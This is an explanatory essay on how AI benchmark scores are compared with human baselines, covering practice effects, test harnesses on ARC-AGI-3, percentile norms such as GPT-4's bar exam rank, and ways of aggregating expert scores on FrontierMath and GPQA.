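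Hu and Lewis also tried a procedure more like the one people go through. The model attempted short sequences of four letters, received feedback on each answer, and moved on to the test after two correct answers in a row. Qwen did not reach the test in ten attempts. Llama still named 99% of letters correctly at 2-back, but its accuracy at 3-back fell from 93% to 62%. One possible reason is that four letters are too few to establish the pattern for a sequence of 24. Giving a model the same kind of practice that people get can evidently put it at a disadvantage.

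People may have had practice that the researcher does not know about. For *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small paid tasks, including many language studies. Each question showed two passages and an instruction. Some instructions asked whether the second passage followed from the first, a standard task in language research called inference. Other instructions were misleading and asked about something else, such as grammar, where the correct answer was the opposite of the inference answer.

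The researchers wondered whether experienced workers would guess that inference was the real task. They compared a pilot of 29 people who said they had never taken part in language research with an earlier pilot of 67 unscreened people. The newcomers did better on inference when told to do it and far worse when told to do something else, so they seem to have followed the instructions more closely. Some of the unscreened workers may have learned from experience what language researchers usually want, a test-specific skill of the sort that raises retest scores.

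This evidence is weak because the groups were small, workers were not randomly assigned to them, and the researchers relied on workers to report their own lack of experience. Webson and colleagues called the results inconclusive and did not exclude experienced workers from the main study.

In another pilot, undergraduates answered 32 questions in a row, and some of the students received feedback. One student was told to judge whether the second passage paraphrased the first, but the feedback marked answers according to the inference task. The student soon noticed this and switched to inference. Another, whose instructions asked about grammar, became confused and scored poorly. Solved examples can therefore change which task a person is doing, as they did for some models in the *n*-back study. Only eight students received feedback, so the pilot cannot show how common either response is.

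### Help from the harness

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A harness tuned on similar tasks is like a crib sheet from a tutor who knows the exam, except that a student may learn something from the sheet, while the model is no better than before once researchers remove the harness. A score achieved with such a harness partly measures the skill of the people who wrote it.

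The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games in its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, then tried the harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that harnesses built for particular games do not carry over to new ones. But the Duke harness did carry over to at least one, because the game on which the model scored 97.1% is not among the three the foundation names as targets.

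A harness can also let a model learn from one task to the next, which is the closest thing to human practice. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through a series of ARC tasks and could keep what it had learned. On tasks it had already met, it spent 37% less in ARC-AGI-2 and 13% less in ARC-AGI-3 than copies with their memory wiped. It saved nothing on new tasks, whereas people keep more than half of their gain when a retest uses different questions. These are initial results from one model that went through each series once, using only the simpler methods of storing what it learned.

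### ARC-AGI-3: first contact for people and models

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to compare people and models on tasks that are new to both. It consists of small puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls.

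The foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, three days a week. It paid them $115 to $140 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. They could try each game only once but could restart the current level. After 20 minutes on a game, staff asked them to finish, and after 30 minutes they had to stop. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation aimed for ten people on each game and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them solved every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

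The people were new to each game but not always to the format. The foundation says they played about nine games per session, although the recorded attempts average only about six per person. Someone on their sixth game had already learned how the controls work and that early levels tend to introduce ideas for later ones.

The foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 and revised the paper on 20 April. The revised version defines the human reference for each level by ranking everyone who completed it by the number of actions they took, and choosing the "upper median". With five completions this is the third-best, and with four it is also the third-best, which is the slower of the middle two. The score for the level is then:

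level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The reference is 12, so a model that takes 24 actions scores (12/24)², or 25%. If the reference were the best player's 8 actions, the same model would score 11%. People who gave up are not in the ranking, so on hard levels the reference comes from a relatively successful group.

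A model that uses fewer actions than the reference can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a limit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth makes up a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. A model that completed only the first two levels at the reference pace would score 20% for the game. The foundation averages these scores over all the games. It stops a model that has used five times the reference number of actions on a level. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

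To keep the games new to models, the foundation published 25 and kept 110 hidden. It made the hidden games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of the hidden games, the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The official leaderboard excludes the public games. To show why, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

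*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists self-reported scores of 36.1% to 100% on public games and scores of 0.87% to 16.53% on hidden ones. Familiarity with the games cannot explain the whole difference, because the systems tested on hidden games also used much smaller models, a single graphics chip and no internet connection.

At release the best model on the semi-private set was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the new model on this set, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from what the model could remember from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning,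 and used OpenAI's method of summarising a conversation that grows too long. The foundation ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

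Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. Without these settings, it had to work out the game afresh after every move. OpenAI ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the foundation's tests of Astra on hidden games support it.

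The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people because it keeps the model's reasoning, and every human tester could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. The Decoder reported that the foundation made this point in reply to OpenAI, saying that its official scores leave out settings specific to one company to keep the comparison fair. The foundation now publishes both scores.

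Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, it learns new games more efficiently than the median person who completed them. The human testers knew nothing about the benchmark beforehand, but it is less clear how new the games were to Astra. The foundation had released three games in July 2025 for a preview competition and the full public set by the following spring, so OpenAI had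 plenty of time to train on similar ones, though outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

### Three ways to match familiarity

In ARC-AGI-3, both the people and the model are new to the task. This design shows how well each copes with something unfamiliar, which suits claims about general reasoning or adaptability. It is expensive because a person is new to each game only once. If each of the 486 testers attended one session, their fees came to at least $56,000 before bonuses, and the ARC Prize Foundation also had to pay a studio to invent the games. Running the model can cost more than testing people. The foundation spent $26,098 to test Astra, which scored 62.7%. That is about $475 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per game to test a person.

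Another option is to give both sides the same practice. This answers the narrower question of what people and models can do after a particular briefing. Testing both sides before and after practice also shows how much each gains. Lampinen's study and the *n*-back study are examples. Practice adds little to the cost of testing the model, since a few worked examples only lengthen the prompt, but researchers have to pay people for their time. Webson and colleagues paid up to $23 for each student's 32 questions, and gave the expense as one reason for not enlarging the pilot.

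Deciding what counts as the same practice for people and models is difficult, because identical materials can help one and hinder the other, as Llama's 3-back result suggests. Researchers could instead give each the preparation that suits it best, but then someone has to judge whether the two preparations are equivalent. Reporting scores with and without practice at least lets readers see how much depends on that judgement.

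The remaining design tests both the people and the model after their scores level off, which suits claims about work that people do every week. On short ability tests, people's scores level off after about three attempts, though they may keep getting faster. Long tasks make this design very expensive. If 20 professionals each do four different eight-hour tasks, the 640 hours of work cost $64,000 at $100 an hour, and four tasks may not be enough for their scores to level off.

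Practice for a model has no natural stopping point. Its score may stay flat for months and then jump when someone builds a better harness. The Next Web reports that, with software from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A developer can also keep training a model on similar tasks until its score approaches 100%, but by then the test is little guide to how the model handles anything else.

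The choice of design could change whether the model or the human players do better. *ARC-AGI-3* also estimates the fewest actions a player who already understood the game would need for each level. People who had practised a game until they stopped improving would presumably need close to that number, well below the first-attempt reference that Astra beat. Astra's lead over beginners therefore doesn't show how it would do against practised players.

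### Why equal exposure may be impossible to establish

To show that a person and a model are equally familiar with a task, a researcher needs to know what each has seen before. People can describe their education and say whether they have taken a similar test, although the Mechanical Turk pilot had to rely on their honesty. Only the developer has the training records for most leading models, and it may not have searched them for anything resembling the test. Webson and colleagues tested two exceptions, T0++, which was trained without any inference tasks, and Flan-T5, which was trained with them. The researchers could not find out whether the training of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had included such tasks, because OpenAI had released so few technical details.

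Even with full records, it would be unclear how to count practice. Twenty years of schooling and a trillion words of text have no common unit, and no clear line separates a similar task from a different one. As a practical rule, the foundation considers two of its own games probably too alike if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Applying such a rule to everything in a model's training data would be infeasible, and nobody can apply it to a person's memories.

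A person who practises a task improves only their own performance, but a company that trains a model on one set of test results can pass the benefit to every copy of the next release. A fair baseline comparison may therefore become unfair after a new release, even if the test and the human scores are the same.

Researchers can still look for signs that familiarity matters by comparing a model's scores on material it is more and less likely to have seen. Microsoft's team did this in its diagnosis study. Its system did about as well on the newest cases as on the older ones, although most of the newest appeared after its models' training data ended. That is good evidence that the system was not just remembering published answers. But the comparison would not detect practice on thousands of similar cases, because such practice would help with old and new cases alike.

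## What does a model's percentile among people mean?

The same score can have very different percentile ranks in different comparison groups. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. A later analysis put the same score at the 68th percentile of one group of candidates, the 62nd of another and the 45th of a third.

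### How test developers build norms

If scores in a group follow a bell curve, a given score's percentile rank depends only on the group's mean and SD. For example, if the SD is 15, a score of 115 is at the 84th percentile in a group with a mean of 100, the 63rd in a group with a mean of 110, and the 37th in a group with a mean of 120.

Test developers estimate these figures by testing a sample of the population the test is for. A purely random sample can miss small groups by chance, so large surveys often use stratified sampling. They divide the population into groups, such as regions or types of school, and draw at random within each. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, uses this method. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a PISA round in which more than 400,000 students in 57 countries represented about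 20 million.

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, has results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries, but about three quarters of them lived in the United States, two thirds were female and their average age was 26. UK Biobank, a British health study, gave a two-minute reasoning test to 168,415 people, but it had recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Near the middle of the range, the standard error of a percentile rank is 50/√*n* points, or about 1.6 points for 1,000 people and 0.2 for 100,000. Testing more people from the same source reduces this random sampling error but does not correct for the people that source leaves out.

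Weighting corrects for some of the imbalance. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but only 30% of the population, and that 40% of graduates and 70% of other people score below 110. In the raw sample, 110 is at the 52nd percentile. If each graduate counts as half a person and everyone else as 1.75, the sample has the same share of graduates as the population, and the same score rises to the 61st percentile. Weighting works only for characteristics the developer has recorded, and it cannot correct for groups missing from the sample.

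Norms also go out of date. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. An average person scored against norms from 20 years earlier would get about 106 instead of 100 and appear to be at the 66th percentile. Publishers therefore periodically test a new sample and reset the average.

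### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, has a maximum score of 400. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work (six essays and two practical exercises). GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, a total of 298. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the total as 297, comfortably above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam.

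OpenAI's technical report called its percentile estimates conservative but cited no source for this one, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a possible source in a March 2023 draft of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, by the researchers who had run the test (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, final version 2024). A footnote in the draft said that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam.

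Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the chart as one that Illinois published for its February 2019 exam. Illinois used a similar exam of its own until that summer, so the chart gives only an approximate conversion. A bigger problem is that many February candidates failed in July, when most law students first sit the exam.

Martínez compared GPT-4's score with three other groups. For July candidates he used the Illinois chart from 2018, and for the other two he estimated the distribution of scores himself:

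| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

His method for first-time candidates starts from their average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled this to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. To estimate the SD, he used the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

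SD = (pass mark − mean) / *z*

Here *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with the failing share of candidates below it. This gives an SD of about 35, so a score of 298 is 0.3 SD above the mean, or at the 62nd percentile.

The figure for those who passed follows from the same curve. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below 298. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says the 48th percentile, which is the value its own table gives for a score of 300.)

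### How repeat candidates raised the rank

In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 bar exam candidates, or 60%, had taken the exam before. Nationally, about 23% of July candidates are repeaters, and they average 16 points lower than first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. People who retake a test tend to improve on their own first score, but these candidates' first scores were well below those of other first-time candidates.

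A rough calculation shows how much the mix matters. Suppose repeaters are also 16 points behind on the written half and have the same SD of 35. Their mean is then about 256, and 89% of them score below 298, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The percentile rank in a mixed group is the weighted average of these two figures:

| Share of repeaters | Percentile rank of a score of 298 |
|---|---|
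| 0% | 62nd |
| 23% | 68th |
| 60% | 78th |

The figure for a 23% share matches the July chart. The figure for a 60% share is still 12 points short of the February chart, so February candidates must differ in other ways too. The first-timers among them seem to be weaker. In Illinois in February 2023, 62% of first-time candidates passed, compared with 68% of all candidates the previous July. Repeaters' scores may also be more tightly bunched than the calculation assumes.

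### Is the score itself right?

Martínez ran the multiple-choice half again and got almost the same result, with 75.6% of questions correct against 75.7% originally. But the prompt affected the percentile nearly as much as the norm group did. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when it was simply told to answer the question, which is the 48th percentile among those who passed. It got 79.5% right, the 82nd percentile, when the prompt included sample questions with explained answers.

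Martínez did not regrade the written half, where the original score is less certain. Bar examiners use a detailed marking guide for each question, train their graders and have them practise on 30 anonymous essays. Katz and colleagues, some of whom are lawyers, compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers published by Maryland. They also gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same marks or higher. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half, although he has no direct evidence that the score was too high.

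Martínez's own figure of the 15th percentile on the written half is probably too low. He assumed that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on that half, which is half the usual pass mark, and he acknowledges that this is implausible. Someone can pass with 130 on the written half and 145 on the multiple-choice half, so the group that passed includes some weaker writers whom he left out. If the correlation between the two halves is 0.7, GPT-4's rank on the written half rises to about the 20th percentile, which is still far below the headline figure.

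Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded some of GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Either point could justify a somewhat higher rank, and norms do go out of date, but neither point justifies comparing GPT-4 with February candidates. They also said the final version of their paper would correct some public misunderstandings. Their draft had focused on GPT-4's score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote.

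The New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez, who prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare it with actual lawyers. However, as he notes in his paper, candidates gain little professionally from scoring above the pass mark, so a ranking of those who passed partly reflects how much more they studied than they needed to.

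### Creativity scores from 100,000 people

The Divergent Association Task asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, based on which words tend to appear together in text. It then measures how similar each pair of words is, using a quantity called cosine similarity:

score = 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity)

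People who score well also tend to do well on other creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025, sampled 500 times each, with 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex. Several models, including GPT-4, beat the human average, but none beat the average of the top half of people. The top 10% of people were even further ahead.

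A model can outscore most people and still score below the average of the top half. On a bell curve, that average is 0.8 SD above the overall mean, at about the 79th percentile. With its temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) raised to 1.5, GPT-4 averaged 85.6 and outscored 72% of people, including about 44% of those in the top half.

Other human samples give different ranks. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same test. They had it pick the most probable word each time, which is unlikely to explain the higher rank because lower temperatures reduced its score in the larger study. A different comparison group is a more plausible explanation, although the version of GPT-4 may also have differed. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing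 Returns in Divergent Creativity*, report a mean of 80.86 and an SD of 6.58 for 26,585 people from 159 countries. By their norms, a score of 85.6 would be at about the 76th percentile. This is approximate because they scored all ten words, while the test's original procedure uses only the first seven valid ones.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that current AI is unlikely to replace people in the most demanding creative jobs. Their norm group does not support this, because they did not record anyone's occupation. They suggest that the top scorers may include writers and editors, but acknowledge that they cannot check. Another part of the study compared the models with a different group of people, whose haiku and film synopses scored higher than the models' on a related measure. The researchers note that these writers were probably more skilled than the general public.

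A more basic problem is that a high percentile on this test is weak evidence that a model is creative. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program pick nouns at random from a dictionary database. With a newer method of measuring word similarity, no family of models scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. They add that Chen and Ding, using the older method, had also found that random words generally scored highest, ahead of GPT-4. A random word picker, which has no creativity, would therefore probably have beaten at least 96% of the people in that study.

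Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues showed that models were responding to the task, because their scores were lower when the prompt simply asked for ten words. But ranking single lists also doesn't measure how repetitive the models are across lists. About 70% of GPT-4's lists included "microscope", while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Asking a thousand people will produce more varied ideas than asking the same model a thousand times, even if the model outranks most of those people on any single list.

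### A norm group of adults who finished school

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a standard comparison group for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of thinking. The paper divides thinking into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing models and people on the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples and tools.

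The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). The researchers want to sample widely because they are interested in the full range of human ability, but they set a minimum age and level of education because real-world tasks draw on skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through schooling.

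This would be a clear improvement on testing whoever is easiest to recruit. The norm would still depend on the choice of education requirement, because excluding people with less schooling raises the average score on most tests. The size of the increase would depend on the countries sampled, since finishing secondary school is nearly universal in some and uncommon in others.

The proposal reports a separate percentile for each of ten faculties, so a strong memory score cannot make up for poor attention. A model that scored above the human sample's median in all ten would meet a stricter standard than matching a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so more people would meet it, but they would still be a minority.

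Burnell and colleagues also describe a model that reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty. They prefer this threshold to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They would still want further checks, since no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

### A scale for the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to compare models with everyone alive. Nobody has given a test to a random sample of the world's population, so they estimate how such a sample would do. They express the difficulty of a question as a level:

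*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of people in the world who would answer correctly, and *B* is the base, the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. If *B* is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. These levels are useful at the top of the range, where a percentile scale puts one person in 100 and one in 10,000 at almost the same position.

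The researchers start with questions from existing tests for which they know the human success rate. A language model rates how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a written description of each level. A language model is then given the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and estimates the success rate for the whole world population. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took PISA could work out a man's walking speed from a formula. To estimate the worldwide rate from this figure, the model has to allow for adults who have forgotten their algebra, people who never went to school, and the effects of age and illness.

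The last step compares the ratings with the estimated success rates to find the right base for each type of ability. The bases range from 1.3 to 32, so each step up the spatial reasoning scale reduces the share of people who succeed by only about a fifth, while each step up the volume scale, which reflects how long a task takes, divides it by 32. Without this correction, a model at level 3 on both scales would seem equally impressive on each. Some of the fits are poor, and for social cognition the estimated difficulty fell as the ratings rose, probably because there were too few hard questions.

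To check the method, the researchers gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. They compared the average error with the error from using the subgroup's rate unchanged:

| Test | Average error of the models' estimates | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 percentage points | 7 points |
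| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 13 points |

On ICAR, the models cut the error roughly in half. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they helped little and may have made the estimates less accurate. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates, but this comparison is approximate because the two calculations used different selections of the data.

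The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates contained almost no information about which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues present this as evidence that the method fails predictably, when a country is culturally distant from the models' training data. Knowing this is helpful, but most people live outside the countries where the method worked best.

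### Can language models help to build the human yardstick?

The method could be called circular because it uses language models to decide how hard a question is for people, then uses the answer to judge language models. Romero and colleagues reply that this is no more circular than basing a unit of length on the average human foot and then using it to measure feet. They are right that a unit can come from the population it later measures. The harder problem is that people's performance was estimated by a language model rather than measured, and language models also supplied the difficulty ratings.

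Mistakes in these estimates would carry over into claims about AI. Suppose 20% of people could answer a question but the model estimates 10%. With a base of 10, the question would be rated level 1 instead of 0.7, and any AI that answers it would look more exceptional than it is. Language models might also rate questions as hard for everyone because the models themselves often get them wrong.

The checks only partly reduce this worry. They rightly compare estimates with real human results, but each subgroup was part of the larger group it was meant to predict, so some agreement was guaranteed. The questions and results were also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. A more convincing test would estimate how people in countries where the method did badly would do on unpublished questions, then compare those estimates with their actual results.

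Until someone does this, the scale is better for comparing models with one another than for estimating how many people could match them. If two models take the same questions, a mistake in the human estimate affects both, but a claim that only one person in 1,000 could do as well depends directly on that estimate. The world's population also includes infants and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues point out, so "human level" on this scale may be easier to reach than if the comparison were with educated, healthy adults.

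### Should the norm be the general population or experts?

A general-population norm makes sense when the claim is about people in general, as claims about AGI are, or when nearly everyone does the task, such as following written instructions. It is of little use for specialised work. Most adults have never studied law, so both GPT-4 and many of the law graduates who failed the bar exam would have ranked near the top of the general population on it.

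A law firm or hospital deciding whether to use a model for professional work needs a comparison with the people who do that work now. Expert norms often rely on small samples. Experts' scores also tend to be close together, so a small error in the model's score can change its rank considerably. In Martínez's figures for the bar exam, for example, a rise from 290 to 300 points moves a candidate up 5 percentile points among February candidates, 11 among July candidates and 17 among those who passed.

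Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may be choosing between a model's advice and their own best guess, which makes untrained adults a reasonable comparison group. But the model could outrank nearly all untrained adults and still give advice that loses the case, so that person also needs to know how often its advice is correct.

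## Should a model be compared with the average expert or the best one?

Whether a model has beaten "human experts" can depend on how researchers combine the experts' scores. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in which eight teams tried 23 questions from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the questions, the best team solved about 26%, and the eight teams together solved 35%. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-medium, solved 22%, which beat the average team but not the best one. Every question it solved was also solved by at least one team.

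A small example shows how the possible baselines differ. Suppose three experts answer six questions:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The average expert scores 50% and the best expert, A, scores 67%. The majority answer is right on the first three questions, so it also scores 50%. Five of the six questions, or 83%, are each solved by at least one expert.

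When tasks have graded marks, researchers can also take the best expert mark on each task and average those marks. This average may be higher than any single expert's, because the best marks can come from different experts. On right-or-wrong questions, it is the share of questions that at least one expert solved.

### How far the best lies above the average

The best score in a group tends to rise as the group grows, even if the extra people are no more able. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected best score is 0.56 standard deviations (SD) above the mean for two people, 0.85 SD for three and 1.54 SD for ten. On a test with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, the best of two would average about 108 and the best of ten about 123. Two studies of equally good experts could therefore report "best human" scores about 15 points apart because one tested two people and the other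 tested ten.

The best score is also partly luck. If the eight FrontierMath teams had been equally good, with a 19% chance on every question, the best would still have scored around 30% by luck. Allowing for differences in difficulty lowers that figure only slightly. The best actual result was 26%, so the results are not evidence that any team was stronger than the others.

Using the best attempt on each task usually sets a higher standard than using the best expert's attempts. Suppose three equally able people each attempt the same eight tasks, and their marks on any one task vary around 100 with an SD of 15. The best mark on each task will average about 113. The highest of the three people's own averages will be only about 104 or 105, because each person's luck mostly cancels out over eight tasks.

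### At least one success in several attempts

If every attempt at a question has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 20%, at least one of two attempts succeeds 36% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeds 83% of the time.

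For eight teams that each solve 19% of the questions, the formula predicts that 81% of the questions will be solved by at least one team, but the actual figure was 35%. The formula overshoots because a question that is too hard for one team is often too hard for the rest. Suppose half the questions are impossible for everyone and each team has a 40% chance on each of the others. The average team still solves 20%, but eight teams solve only 49% between them, and adding more teams could not raise the total above 50%.

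The same applies to repeated runs of a model. Researchers call the share of questions solved at least once in *k* runs "pass@*k*". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the benchmark's hardest tier. The model solved six problems, or 12.5%, in each run. If the runs were independent, they would be expected to solve 23% of the problems between them, but they solved eight, or 17%. Four problems were solved in both runs, while independent runs would be expected to have fewer than one in common.

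Different models can share weaknesses too. In preliminary tests on the competition questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five as o4-mini-medium.

Comparing one run of a model with all the problems solved by any of eight teams is unfair to the model, as Epoch AI points out, because the people had more tries. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once by October 2025. That figure combines the successes of different models, so comparing it with the average team's score would favor the models.

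Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that entered the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model generated many candidate programs for each problem. Submitting 50 of them at random would have earned 156 points on average, but a method for picking the promising ones raised the score to 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no such method, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The contest's scoring identified the successful programs, but a customer with 10,000 untested programs could not easily tell which ones worked.

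### Majority answers and average ratings

A majority vote doesn't require an answer key, so it is closer to how a real panel works. A majority baseline can be higher or lower than the average expert's score. If three independent experts each have a 70% chance of being right, at least two of them will be right 78% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, at least two will be right 10% of the time.

A model can answer the same question many times and submit its most common answer. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when it submitted the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. OpenAI used the 93% figure to place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, although each student sits the exam once. Taking the most common answer helped less on GPQA Diamond,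 a science test, where it raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

In tasks that call for judgement, researchers often use the average of several experts' ratings as the reference. This can make a model look better than an expert when it is not. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) compared models' ratings with those of two experts, who differed from each other by 10.67 points on average. Some models' ratings were closer than that to the experts' average. The paper describes this as a statistical artefact, because averaging removes some of the noise in the two experts' ratings. If everyone's errors were independent and equally large, a third expert's ratings would also be closer to the average, differing from it by about 9.2 points.

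*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares a panel of models with a panel of people, which is fairer than comparing the models with one person. Fifteen reviewers rated 71 civil service tasks for their exposure to AI. A single reviewer's ratings had an average correlation of 0.66 with the reviewers' consensus, while the average of several models' ratings had a correlation of 0.89. When the researchers divided the reviewers into groups of seven and eight, the models had no lead over the larger group. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the smaller group's ratings, compared with 0.89 for the larger group's.

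### GPQA: the average specialist

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by PhD-level experts. Two other experts from the same field answered each question. They agreed with the question writer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear slips. Nobody answered questions in all three sciences, as a model must, so the baseline is the average score of specialists in their own fields.

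Most developers report scores on the Diamond set, which contains 198 questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. These answers helped determine which questions were included, so the same experts' accuracy on the set is necessarily high, and a fair baseline needs new people. OpenAI recruited some, all with PhDs, in 2024 but did not give their number in its announcement. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a news report that puts their score at just under 70%.

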